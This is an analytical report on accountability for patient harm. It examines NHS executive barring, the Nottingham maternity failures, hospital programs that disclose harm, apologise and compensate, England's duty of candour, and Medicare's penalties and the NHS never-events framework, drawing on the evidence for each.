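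MPs have tried to add other duties to the Health Bill. One amendment, listed in Munt's *The Health Bill* (2026), would have made each member of a trust board individually responsible for reporting medical malpractice. Ministers had already rejected a broader legal duty for NHS leaders to record, consider and respond to every concern about care. Respondents to the 2025 consultation overwhelmingly supported that duty, but the government decided it would be complex, expensive and possibly harmful to openness. Thirlwall's protocol on deliberate harm is narrower than that duty, and so easier to enforce.

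The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, often called the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster and the official cover-up that followed, would provide another way to hold executives to account. It would create penalties for public officials who mislead the public or obstruct inquiries and investigations, and replace the old offence of misconduct in public office with offences defined by Parliament. It would do little about executives who fail but don't hide it. The Bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by autumn 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Committee stage Amendments on Public Office (Accountability) Bill*.

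### Maternity care as a test of the reforms

Two reviews of maternity care show how far behaviour had changed by 2026. Donna Ockenden, a senior midwife, published her review of Nottingham University Hospitals in June. It covered about 2,500 families, more than any previous NHS maternity review. Valerie Amos, a former cabinet minister, led a national investigation of maternity and neonatal services.

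All the sanctions created after Stafford were available at Nottingham. The fitness test had applied to its directors since 2014, and the Care Quality Commission could prosecute the trust from 2015. In 2018 midwives warned the trust's managers that short staffing could lead to a disaster. A baby, Wynter Andrews, died in 2019 after serious failings in her care. The Commission rated the maternity service inadequate in 2020, and three more babies died in 2021 after unsafe care. Courts fined the trust £800,000 in 2023 for the Andrews case and about £1.6 million in 2025 for the other three.

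The first fine therefore came too late to prevent any of the four deaths. The inadequate rating came in time but did not make the service safe. In 2025 the police began investigating the trust for possible corporate manslaughter.

Staff also felt ignored at trusts other than Nottingham. Rob Behrens, a former health service ombudsman, told the Thirlwall Inquiry that reviews of East Kent and of Shrewsbury and Telford had found staff who did not think their leaders respected their work. He said that concerns about staff welfare and culture had come second or third to productivity, finance and staffing. Francis found something similar at Stafford, although both reviews include years before the reforms.

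In interim reflections in December 2025, Amos counted 748 recommendations on maternity and neonatal care from the previous decade and asked why services were still failing. The government responded in September 2026 with a plan for a single tracker of such recommendations, and a taskforce to turn the Ockenden and Amos reviews into an action plan by the end of the year. Kark had also struggled, after he reported, to find out who was in charge of his own, smaller set of recommendations or whether anyone was acting on them.

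These reviews cannot show how well the average trust is run, because ministers order them where something has gone badly wrong. Nobody has measured the quality of NHS boards consistently since 2013, so leadership may have improved elsewhere. But the sanctions were aimed at the worst boards, and at Nottingham they came too late or did too little. The Nottingham case gives more reason to doubt the existing measures than the barring scheme, which nobody has tried.

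### The case against punishing executives

Critics' most practical worry is recruitment. Kark supports a regulator but warned that trusts already struggle to find good board members, and that a badly introduced scheme could make this harder. The government shares the concern. It is offering higher pay to attract capable managers to struggling trusts, but the threat of a ban could deter them. A new chief executive at such a trust inherits its understaffed wards and old complaints, and may have to answer for harm that began under a predecessor.

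Thirlwall's chapter on managers gives this worry some support. It quotes Lord Darzi, a surgeon who reviewed the NHS in 2024, saying the problem was "not too many managers but too few with the right skills". It also cites Gordon Messenger, a retired general who reviewed NHS leadership and thought some people reached the top without proven skills while some capable leaders never got the opportunity. Removing bad managers through a barred list does not train their replacements. Cordery (2025), deputy chief executive of NHS Providers, which represents trusts, supported barring people for serious misconduct but questioned whether regulation should aim only to do that.

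A second worry is defensive management. An executive who fears a complaint to the HCPC might commission an outside review of every problem, suspend any accused clinician, and write minutes for a future tribunal instead of for colleagues. This would recreate among executives the fear that the no-blame movement tried to remove. The evidence that frightened nurses report fewer errors makes it plausible that frightened executives would tell their boards and regulators less. But nobody has shown this for NHS executives, and those at Chester were secretive without any threat of a ban.

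The Cost of Living blog post *Ultimately a regulation is a signal of design failure* adds that professional regulation did not deter Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered patients, or Ian Paterson, a surgeon who performed needless breast operations. It also points out that Francis criticised the board at Stafford as a whole, not individual managers. The first argument proves little, since few people expect professional regulation to prevent murder, and the main purpose of a ban is to stop someone from repeating their misconduct elsewhere. The second argument is stronger because when ten directors together approve a cut in nursing, it may be impossible to say who was guilty of misconduct, and a scheme that judges individuals may find nobody responsible.

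The fairest objection is that boards do not set their own budgets. A trust must use the money ministers provide to treat whoever arrives, and Thirlwall herself wrote that hospital services for babies and children had long been underfunded. Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) predicts that the Bill will shift power over the NHS towards central government, and warns that this makes it easier to announce too many targets and to fire competent managers for problems outside their control.

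Underfunding did not excuse the Stafford board, however. The board chose to seek foundation status and cut spending on nursing to get it. A board with too little money can still say publicly which services it can no longer run safely, close beds, or refuse a savings target. Executives should answer for those choices and for whether they told the truth about the results, but not for the size of the budget. The scheme's focus on serious misconduct roughly matches that distinction, but it lets honest but incompetent managers move to another trust.

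It also matters who makes the decision, because a health secretary who sets a trust's budget has an interest in blaming its chief executive when care fails. An amendment recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29*, from the Health Bill's committee stage in June 2026, would have kept ministers and their advisers out of decisions to appoint, suspend or remove trust leaders. Under the barring scheme, the HCPC would decide whether to ban a manager, with an appeal to a court. This would protect managers from a permanent ban on political grounds, though ministers could still press for their dismissal.

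## Disclosure, apology and compensation for harmed patients

Patients harmed by their care may need an explanation, an apology and money for further care. Fining a trust or barring an executive does little to meet these needs. In a communication-and-resolution program, a hospital tells patients when care has harmed them, investigates, apologises and offers compensation where the care was substandard. The hospital has to judge whether the care was good enough, but because it answers for the harm as an institution, it can admit fault and pay without first deciding which clinician to blame.

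A veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, began disclosing harm to patients, apologizing and offering compensation in 1987, and the University of Michigan followed in 2001. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) reports that Medicare recently began requiring American hospitals to state whether they have such a program.

### How a program works

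Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes*, describe the version that six Massachusetts hospitals adopted:

1. **Disclosure.** Staff, the patient or a lawyer alerts the hospital's risk managers, who handle injuries and legal claims. Someone tells the patient what has happened and records the conversation.
2. **Support.** The hospital offers the clinicians involved help from colleagues and coaching on how to talk to the patient.
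3. **Investigation.** The hospital asks whether the harm was serious, whether medical care caused it, and whether that care fell below the accepted standard. If all three answers are yes, or if the patient has given notice of a lawsuit, the hospital's liability insurer reviews the case too.
4. **Explanation and apology.** The hospital and insurer meet the patient, who may bring a lawyer. They explain the findings, apologise in a way that fits the case, and ask what the patient needs.
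5. **Offer or refusal.** If the case meets the three criteria, the patient gets an offer of money without having to sue. If not, the hospital explains why, though it may still waive a bill as a gesture of goodwill.
6. **Prevention.** The hospital passes what it has learned to the staff who work on safety.

A patient who is refused compensation can still sue. When Michigan thought there had been no error, it explained why and, if necessary, defended the claim vigorously.

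### One injury, with and without a program

*Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old man who has emergency surgery for a blocked bowel. Three days later, a routine scan shows the team left a sponge inside him, although the sponge count was recorded as correct. The hospital removes the sponge and interviews the team, who explain that they were busy with an unscheduled case. Hospital leaders visit the patient, apologise, tell him he deserves compensation and describe their plans for a new counting policy, retraining and audits.

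The patient then asks the leaders what they will do about the incompetent nurses. The surgeon had told the patient that morning that inexperienced staff could not count. The leaders investigate again and find that both members of the nursing team had more than five years' experience and good evaluations. The surgeon had taken a phone call while closing the wound, shouted at a nurse and refused her request to repeat the count. He had also appeared in three earlier cases. The hospital orders a review of his practice and health, tells the patient that the team was not incompetent, and agrees a settlement.

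Without a program, this patient would have had to find a lawyer, who might have declined the case because the patient had recovered well and the damages would be small. If he had sued, the hospital would typically have passed the claim to a defence lawyer and probably settled quietly, since a forgotten sponge is hard to defend. In Michigan, claims against individually insured doctors took about four and a half years to close. Hickson and colleagues think the hospital's leaders might never have heard about the case, and the surgeon would have carried on as before.

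Hickson and Boothman helped build such programs, so their invented case shows what one can achieve at its best. It also shows how a systems explanation can miss the main problem. In its first investigation, the hospital blamed a busy evening and proposed retraining the nurses, and only the patient's question led it to the surgeon.

### Claims and costs

Hospitals' greatest fear was that admitting errors would bring many lawsuits. The earliest evidence against this came from the veterans' hospital in Lexington, in Kraman and Hamm's *Risk management* (1999). According to California Healthline's *MEDICAL MISTAKES*, *Risk management* compared the hospital's malpractice payments from 1990 to 1996 with those of 35 similar veterans' hospitals, and only six of those paid less. Lexington had once been in the most expensive quarter of its group, so part of its improvement may be regression to the mean.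 Veterans also sue the federal government instead of the doctor, and without a jury, so other hospitals could not count on the same result.

Michigan provided a better test. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. In the table, "before" means before July 2001. "After" means from February 2003, when the disclosure program was fully running, in the first three rows, and from July 2001 in the others.

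| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Average liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | −59% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 | −40% |

The study had no comparison hospital, and claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. A 1994 state law had capped some damages and required patients to give six months' notice before suing. But the hospital's claim rate had been steady until the program began, and its actuaries had expected it to stay steady. Costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below their forecast. The results are strong evidence that openness did not cause the feared surge in claims, and weaker evidence that it saved money.

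Although the program promises compensation, the last row of the table shows that fewer patients received money and that the share of closed claims that ended in payment fell from 50.5% to 42.8%. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that the hospital may have injured fewer people, that an honest explanation may have satisfied some patients, or that the hospital had stopped paying to get rid of weak claims. But some patients who deserved money may not have received it. The study could not rule this out because the hospital's records did not show whether the hospital or the patient had started a claim.

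In *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs*, Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) found that only 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit. Duff-Brown (2017), in *In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits*, reports that 9% of the 989 events met the criteria for compensation, with a median payment of $75,000 and a maximum of $2 million. Reviewers thought that the care had met the accepted standard in about three-quarters of cases, so the program mostly gave explanations rather than money.

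Few injured patients sue anyway, so the 5% figure is not as low as it sounds. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* (Quick, 2022) cites an official estimate that only 4% of people harmed by healthcare in England make a claim. The median payment is also hard to compare with the national median of about $225,000 for successful malpractice plaintiffs, because those plaintiffs probably had worse injuries on average.

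A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals did have a comparison group of similar hospitals without a program. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, found that trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the hospitals. Other measures did not change significantly, and none got worse at any hospital. This is the best support for the conclusion that a hospital can be honest and offer compensation without paying more overall, but it does not support promises of savings as large as Michigan's.

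### Missing evidence on safety

A hospital that investigates every serious injury should learn more than one that investigates only lawsuits. The Massachusetts investigations led to ideas such as electronic tags for surgical sponges, new labels for high-risk drugs and coloured socks for patients likely to fall. Leape wanted this kind of redesign, but the evaluations did not measure whether injuries became less common.

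In Michigan, staff reported 2,660 incidents in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. Telling patients about errors evidently did not deter staff from reporting them. But reports had already risen sevenfold in the three years before the program, and more reports do not necessarily mean safer patients.

Staff opinions give little more support. *Comparison of Health Care Worker Satisfaction* (Friedson, Humphreys and colleagues, 2023) used surveys from 56 hospitals in one American group, 19 of which began using a program between 2016 and 2019. After a hospital's first case, staff agreement that management held everyone to the same standard rose by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Staff were no more likely to say they would feel safe as patients there.

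*Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors*, a wider search, included 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of them about these programs. None measured deaths or injuries. Thomas Gallagher, one of the programs' leading advocates, called their link to safety "largely theoretical" in Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*. Hospitals could test the link by starting programs at different times, as the hospitals in Friedson's study did, and reviewing random samples of patient records from before and after.

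### Disclosure without compensation

Some hospitals adopted disclosure conversations but seldom offered compensation. At five hospitals in New York City, reporting and communication improved, but patients received an offer in only one in six cases where substandard care had caused harm. According to Mello and colleagues, insurers preferred to wait for a formal demand unless the error was obvious, the harm serious and the family already complaining. State health department officials had designed the program, and most of the hospitals' top leaders were indifferent to it or openly opposed.

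A hospital that approaches only the patients who are likely to sue defeats the purpose of disclosure, because it is still managing its legal risk. Patients who don't know that an error injured them get nothing, although they need disclosure most because they don't know to ask.

Six facilities in Washington State put only 30 events through their program in 20 months. Some doctors there had a different insurer from the hospital, and one insurer might agree to an early offer while the other refused. In Massachusetts, a single insurer handled most cases, full-time project managers pressed for decisions, and written criteria made it harder to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Liability and health insurers helped fund the Massachusetts research, and the researchers had ties to the alliance that promoted the program, so their explanation of its success may be somewhat generous.

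Doctors also worry about the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments that hospitals check before they let a doctor practise. A payment on behalf of a named doctor goes into the record even if the hospital thinks the system was mostly at fault, so the doctor has a reason to resist a settlement that the patient deserves. Michigan largely avoided the problem by settling in the institution's name, which was easier because it employed nearly all its doctors and insured them through its own company. Kachalia and colleagues warn that doctors elsewhere may be less willing to settle.

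When a hospital pays settlements in its own name, a future employer may not learn that a doctor's errors led to several of them, much as NHS trusts unknowingly hired directors with agreed references. Michigan kept a full claims history for each clinician and disclosed it when required. Hospitals that pay in their own name should do at least that, and use the history to look for patterns like the surgeon's three earlier cases.

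### England's duty of candour

England made disclosure a legal requirement but did not link it to compensation. The duty of candour, which the Francis inquiry into Mid Staffordshire had recommended, has applied to NHS trusts since November 2014 and to other care providers since April 2015. It covers unintended or unexpected incidents that appear to have caused death, severe or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm. For trusts, it also covers incidents that could still cause such outcomes. Moderate harm includes an unplanned return to surgery or extra time in hospital. The organisation must tell the patient or family as soon as it reasonably can, give a truthful account, offer support, apologise and follow up in writing.

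The man with the sponge would qualify, because he needed an unplanned procedure. A patient who suffered a known complication after flawless surgery would also qualify, because the duty does not depend on fault. But the trust would not have to offer either of them money. If the man with the sponge wanted compensation and the trust did not offer it, he would have to bring a negligence claim.

The apology only has to express sorrow or regret. Under an English law dating from 2006, an apology is not by itself an admission of liability, but Quick found no evidence that this has led to more or better apologies. In a survey of people who had made negligence claims, only 31% said they had received an apology.

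The legal duty falls on organisations. Doctors and nurses have a separate professional duty to be honest with patients, which also covers less serious harm, and their regulators can discipline them for breaching it. Quick agrees with placing the legal duty on organisations, which can set policy and train staff, but regrets that the law does not require them to provide staff with training or support.

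### Weak enforcement

The Care Quality Commission enforces the duty but has no specific system for monitoring it, and considers it as part of its general inspections. By 2018 it had taken 15 actions against NHS trusts, and its usual response to a breach was to require better training. The first fines were tiny:

- Bradford Teaching Hospitals paid £1,250 in 2019 for taking too long to apologise to a family whose baby had died.
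- Royal Cornwall Hospitals paid £16,250 the same year for 13 breaches, or £1,250 each.
- University Hospitals Plymouth paid £1,600 in the first case to reach court, after failing to explain or apologise for what had happened to a 91-year-old patient who died.

Such sums cannot deter a hospital with a budget of hundreds of millions of pounds, though bad publicity might.

Compliance with the legal duty to inform families was poor even when trusts had already reported the harm to another body. In 2017, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, set up a scheme for trusts to report severe brain injuries at birth within 30 days. In the first year, only 77% of trusts had told the families about the injuries they reported, and 30% of families had been invited to take part in the investigation. The Countess of Chester Hospital was under the same legal duty during the years it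 left parents uninformed.

The 2023 report *Broken trust*, by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), reviewed 22 complaints, closed over three years, in which PHSO had found that a death was probably avoidable. PHSO staff also interviewed the families involved. Poor investigations, inadequate apologies and a lack of honesty had often made the families' suffering worse, and local investigations had repeatedly missed errors that PHSO later found. PHSO called it "unacceptable" that trusts were still failing in the duty of candour nearly ten years after it began.

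Twenty-two complaints cannot show how often trusts break the duty, because families who received a good explanation seldom go to the Ombudsman. But many badly treated families give up before they get that far. The Ombudsman recommended more independent advocates for families and a government review of the duty.

### Current reforms

The Department of Health and Social Care asked for evidence on the duty of candour in April 2024 and published the findings that November, ahead of a final response. *Only 2 in 5 see the Duty of Candour as being clear*, an article by AvMA, a charity for harmed patients, reports that 261 people and organisations responded. Only 40% thought the duty's purpose was clear and well understood. According to Browne Jacobson, a law firm, some respondents described the duty as a tick-box exercise that staff carried out without compassion.

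Parliament has been considering a tougher duty of candour in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law. The House of Commons passed it unanimously in July 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). According to the law firm Capsticks, the Bill would for the first time place a statutory duty of candour on individuals, including NHS officials, with criminal penalties. It would also give bereaved families more publicly funded legal help at inquests.

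The new duty would apply mainly to inquiries, investigations and inquests, whereas the existing one begins soon after the injury. A manager who lied to a coroner could be prosecuted, but a trust that gave a patient a vague explanation would still be subject only to the existing duty, with its small fines. In its briefing *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), the legal charity Public Law Project asked MPs to extend the new duty to the Ombudsman's investigations. That would help families whose complaints never lead to an inquest.

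Candour can also conflict with the confidentiality that protects HSSIB's witnesses. Quick argues that HSSIB is wrong to withhold what staff tell it from the patients whose injuries it is investigating. The conflict is limited in practice, because the trust must still give the family a truthful account.

### Families who want a named person held responsible

None of the program evaluations described here asked families whether an answer from the institution was enough. In the survey of English claimants, the main reasons for claiming were to get an explanation, to get an apology and to prevent the same thing from happening again. This suggests that many families want what these programs offer. But people who mainly want someone punished may go to a professional regulator or the police instead, so a survey of claimants would miss them. Claimants who want to prevent another injury may also want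 to stop a particular doctor.

The case that led to the professional duty of candour shows that money and an admission of liability may not be enough. Robbie Powell was ten when he died in 1990 of Addison's disease, a treatable disorder of the adrenal glands. A hospital paediatrician had suspected the disease and written to his family doctor, but nobody told his parents. There was evidence that two family doctors later forged a referral letter and backdated it to before his death. The health authority admitted negligence and paid £80,000. Robbie's father, Will Powell, kept campaigning because he wanted the truth about what the doctors had done. He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which said that doctors then had no legal duty to give bereaved parents a truthful account.

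A program can meet part of this demand by having the clinician attend the meeting, explain what happened and apologise in person. This holds the clinician responsible in Parker and Davies's sense of answering for the harm, and it need not involve punishment. The surgeon in the hypothetical case avoided the meeting, saying he had an emergency. The leaders later told the patient there was "more to the story", but in the published account they do not tell him they were reviewing the surgeon's conduct.

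Hospitals have good reasons to keep a clinician's health and employment records private. But they could tell a patient that one person's behaviour contributed to the injury, and that the hospital has acted on it, without giving details of the clinician's health. If the conduct was reckless or dishonest, such as forging a letter, the hospital should also refer the clinician to the regulator or the police. A settlement should never require the family to stay silent.

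## Payment penalties for preventable harm in hospitals

Besides compensating patients for individual injuries, American hospitals can lose money based on how often patients are harmed in their care. Medicare has made such deductions since 2008. It keeps the money, and nobody has to decide which clinician was at fault. The penalties are meant to make injuries cost the hospital money, so that managers, who control staffing and equipment, will prevent more of them. The evidence that this works is weak, partly because the penalties depend on many factors other than safety.

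### The first list of never events

A never event is an incident that should not occur, such as surgery on the wrong body part. In 2002 the National Quality Forum, an American nonprofit that sets standards for measuring healthcare, published a list of 27. To qualify, an event had to be serious, easy to identify and usually preventable, and its risk had to depend heavily on the hospital's own policies and procedures. The list included giving a patient incompatible blood and discharging a baby to the wrong person. Unforeseeable allergic reactions were excluded because they can happen even when care is good.

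The Forum drew up the list so that states could require hospitals to report the same events, much as the Institute of Medicine had wanted. It did not design the list for setting payments.

### Medicare's refusal to pay for complications

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed sum for each admission, based on the diagnosis, and pays more if the patient has complications. A hospital could therefore earn more from a patient it had injured. According to *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, Daniels and colleagues, 2015), Medicare stopped counting eight complications towards the higher payment in October 2008 if they began in hospital. Officials called all eight "never events", but they included catheter infections, which were not on the Forum's list and which even careful hospitals cannot always prevent.

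The sums were small. Suppose Medicare pays $10,000 for a patient with pneumonia and $15,000 if there is a major complication. If the patient falls and breaks a hip in the hospital, the hospital now gets $10,000 instead of $15,000. But if the patient also has heart failure, which also counts as a major complication, the hospital still gets $15,000 and loses no money because of the fall.

Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, found that nonpayment had no measurable effect on infections. They followed 398 hospitals or hospital systems from January 2006 to March 2011. Bloodstream and urinary infections from catheters were already falling before the nonpayment rule, and the trend did not change significantly afterwards. Pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the rule did not cover, was also falling.

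Waters and colleagues had data from 1,381 hospitals, though at most 699 of them reported infections. After the rule, the trend improved by 11% for bloodstream infections and 10% for urinary infections. Severe pressure ulcers and injuries from falls did not change significantly. Waters and colleagues suggested that the rule worked where hospitals already knew how to prevent the harm. In 2006 Pronovost had reported that a project he led in Michigan cut bloodstream infections by up to 66% across more than 100 intensive care units. By contrast, one review found that the best programmes might prevent only about 20% of falls, and Medicare admitted that it had not identified specific guidelines for preventing injuries from falls.

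That explanation is plausible, but the infection result is fragile. Waters and colleagues had only nine months of infection data from before the rule. Infections seemed to rise slightly in those months, possibly by chance, and the estimated benefit assumes that they would have kept rising. Lee's data cover almost three years before the rule and show infections falling, so they are the better guide. The Michigan project could also explain some of the later improvement, since other hospitals were copying it.

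If money had driven the change, the hospitals most dependent on Medicare should have improved most. A study of 867,584 patients, summarised by Mathias (2017) in *Effect of Medicare’s Nonpayment Program on HACs*, gives this idea some support. But the two main improvements, relative to the quarter of hospitals least dependent on Medicare, were in the second and third quarters, whereas one would expect improvement to rise steadily with dependence.

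### How the 1% penalty works

Congress created a broader penalty in 2010, and Medicare began to apply it in October 2014. Under the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores lose 1% of their standard Medicare payments for the year, including payments for patients who came to no harm. The score combines five kinds of infection with an index of other complications, such as sepsis after surgery, that Medicare calculates from billing records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates it as follows:

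1. For each kind of infection, CMS divides the number of cases the hospital reported by the number predicted from the characteristics of its patients and facilities. A ratio above 1 means more infections than predicted.
2. It limits extreme results by moving anything beyond the 5th or 95th percentile to that percentile.
3. It subtracts the average for all hospitals and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely hospitals differ. The result is a z-score, and a positive one is worse than average.
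4. It averages the hospital's z-scores, giving each the same weight.
5. It penalises every hospital whose average is above the 75th percentile.

A hospital can have more than twice the predicted number of surgical infections and receive no payment penalty. In an example from CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program*, a hospital's ratio of observed to predicted surgical infections is 2.353. The average is 0.965 and the standard deviation is 0.7127, so the hospital's z-score is 1.95. But it does better than average on four other measures, so its total score is −0.08, which brings no penalty.

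The table compares two invented hospitals that differ by one infection. It uses the same average and standard deviation, and a cut-off of 0.33, which is close to the real cut-off for the 2020 financial year.

| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical infections predicted | 4 | 4 |
| Surgical infections reported | 6 | 7 |
| Ratio | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Z-score for surgical infections | 0.75 | 1.10 |
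| Sum of the other five z-scores | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Total score (sum of all six, divided by six) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Loss if Medicare pays the hospital $40 million a year | $0 | $400,000 |

Hospital Y loses $400,000 because of its seventh infection, and an eighth would not increase the penalty. The hospital with the worst score in the country also loses 1%. CMS always penalises a quarter of hospitals, so it would penalise the same number even if infections halved everywhere.

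### Whether the 1% penalty reduced harm

Researchers at the University of Michigan have done much of the work on this question, and *Evaluating and Improving CMS' Hospital Safety Program* (Ryan, Lawton and Sheetz, 2020) summarises it. The group's strongest test, published in 2019, compared hospitals just above the first year's penalty cut-off with hospitals just below it. These hospitals are nearly alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the penalty. The data covered 3,238 hospitals and about 15 million Medicare patients.

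Penalised hospitals started with 2.72 of the targeted conditions per 1,000 episodes of care, compared with 2.06 at other hospitals. The penalty was associated with a fall of 0.16 per 1,000, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 0.53 to a rise of 0.20. Readmissions and deaths did not change significantly either. A useful effect is still possible, since a fall of 0.53 would be about a fifth of the penalised hospitals' starting rate. The comparison also measures only what happens after a hospital is penalised, so it would have missed any effect if the threat of a penalty had made every hospital near the cut-off safer.

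Some evidence is consistent with the threat of penalties having an effect. Mathias (2021), in *Changes in hospital-acquired conditions, mortality after HACRP*, describes another Michigan study, of nearly nine million surgical patients. Rates of the targeted conditions fell after Congress passed the 2010 law and fell further after Medicare announced the details in 2013, but deaths within 30 days did not change. However, hospitals were also running other safety programmes in those years. The Michigan researchers looked for an additional improvement in their own state and found none. Ryan said in the University of Michigan's *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes* that the study "questions whether this program should exist at all".

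The newest evaluation also found no clear effect. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after colon surgery and hysterectomy, which count towards the penalty, with infections after operations that do not. After the penalties began, infections after colon surgery rose by about 3 per 1,000 discharges relative to those after gallbladder and appendix operations, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 3 to a rise of 10. The other main comparisons were also inconclusive, though one alternative definition of infection gave a significant fall for colon surgery.

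Gai relied on billing codes, which identify infections poorly, and the main analysis covers only the first year of penalties. The same surgical teams may also have become more careful in every operation, which would hide a benefit. Gai cites a 2024 study of 2,896 hospitals that found significant reductions between 2013 and 2020, but that study had little data from before the programme. Together, the studies make a large effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

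The rules CMS issued in August 2026 continue the Medicare penalty for the 2027 financial year, according to the Virginia Department of Health.

### Small sums and changing measurements

The penalties total about $350 million a year. *A business case for diagnostic stewardship*, a 2026 guide for infection specialists, estimates the cost to a typical 200-bed community hospital at $200,000 to $600,000. That could pay for a few nurses, but it is small compared with ordinary changes in Medicare's prices. IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* puts the basic increase for 2027 at 2.3%, so a penalised hospital would still be paid more per patient than the year before.

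The guide also explains that hospitals can avoid the penalty more cheaply by testing fewer patients. Stricter rules on when to order a test can reduce recorded cases of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, by 75% and recorded urinary infections from catheters by 30%. Such rules often improve care, because unnecessary tests pick up harmless bacteria and lead to unnecessary antibiotics. But the hospital's score improves whether or not fewer patients become ill. A hospital that looks harder for harm appears more dangerous, as in Edmondson's study of drug errors, and may therefore have to pay the penalty.

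A hospital's score can also change because the scoring rules change. Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement matters*, scored one set of data from 1,704 hospitals under the rules for each year from 2015 to 2018. Each set of rules penalised 426 hospitals, but only about 15% of those were the same under all four. The main reason was changes to the index of complications. Accidental cuts during surgery made up 38% of the index in 2017 and less than 1% in 2018, after CMS began to weight complications by how much they hurt patients as well as how often they happened.

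That was a sensible correction, but CMS generally announced such changes after the measurement period had ended, so hospitals could not respond. The study probably exaggerates the problem for large hospitals, because most of the penalised hospitals in its sample had no infection data and their scores depended entirely on the index.

### Chance and small hospitals

Serious infections are rare enough that chance strongly affects a hospital's count. Hospital Y had seven surgical infections when CMS predicted four. A hospital whose true rate matched the prediction would have seven or more about one time in nine.

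*The impact of surgical volume on hospital ranking* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often hospitals are misranked at different surgical volumes. It used records of 39,468 colon operations at 149 hospitals over three years, in which 3.1% of patients developed a serious infection. CMS leaves out hospitals with less than one predicted infection, which removed 15. Of the other 134, only four had at least an 80% chance of ranking in the worst-performing quarter of hospitals if they belonged there. A hospital needed about 850 operations to have that chance. With fewer than 200, a hospital that did not belong in the worst quarter had more than a 10% chance of being ranked there.

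Averaging six measures cancels out some of this luck, so the total score is more reliable than a ranking on colon surgery alone, but it still changes considerably from year to year. In *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues (2024) followed 761 hospitals that CMS penalised in 2020. In 2021, 268 of them avoided a penalty, and 267 other hospitals received one. Some of the 268 may have become safer, but consecutive scores share about a year of infection data, so genuine improvement should usually appear more slowly.

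### Hospitals with sicker and poorer patients

CMS penalises teaching and safety-net hospitals more often than others. According to Serpa and colleagues, 56% of the hospitals that train the most doctors paid the penalty in 2020, compared with 22% of hospitals that train none. Among safety-net hospitals, which treat the largest shares of low-income patients, 33% paid, compared with 22% of the rest. CMS had changed its method in 2018 and 2019, partly in response to complaints about this disparity, but the proportions of teaching and safety-net hospitals among those penalised had not changed significantly since 2015.

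These hospitals may really be less safe. They may also treat patients who are more likely to catch an infection in any hospital, or detect more of the infections that occur. Ryan and colleagues think the adjustment for patient risk is inadequate, partly because it ignores whether surgery was an emergency and whether the patient had a weak immune system. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues cite research in which penalised hospitals did better than others on several other quality measures. If their scores are wrong, the penalty takes money from the hospitals that most need it to care for poor patients.

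### England's never events without fines

The NHS adopted its own list of never events in 2009, with a stricter test of preventability than the American one. NHS England's *Never Events framework* defines them as "wholly preventable", because national guidance provides strong barriers that every hospital should have in place. One such barrier is a syringe connector that does not fit the wrong line. An event can qualify even if it did not cause serious harm.

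For several years, the NHS bodies that bought hospital care could refuse to pay for treatment that involved a never event. NHS Improvement, which then oversaw NHS trusts, abolished this penalty in 2018 because it thought it reinforced a culture of blame. Hospitals still have to report never events and learn from them.

NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* gives a provisional count of 403 never events between April 2025 and March 2026. These included 166 operations or injections at the wrong site or on the wrong patient, 121 objects left inside patients and 50 wrong implants. *Never Events* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2025) gives a count of 370 for 2023/24. The difference could be due to chance, better reporting or more errors. The counts also cannot show the effect of ending the fines, because the NHS revised the list of never events in the year the fines ended.

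The definition was the weak point, because many events on the list have no strong barrier to prevent them. Thirty-eight of the 403 were nerve blocks, injections that numb part of the body, given in the wrong place. Preventing these errors still depends largely on people marking and checking the correct side, so calling them wholly preventable suggests that somebody was careless. In a 2024 consultation with 854 responses, 8% of respondents thought the framework was effective and 66% considered it unfit for purpose.

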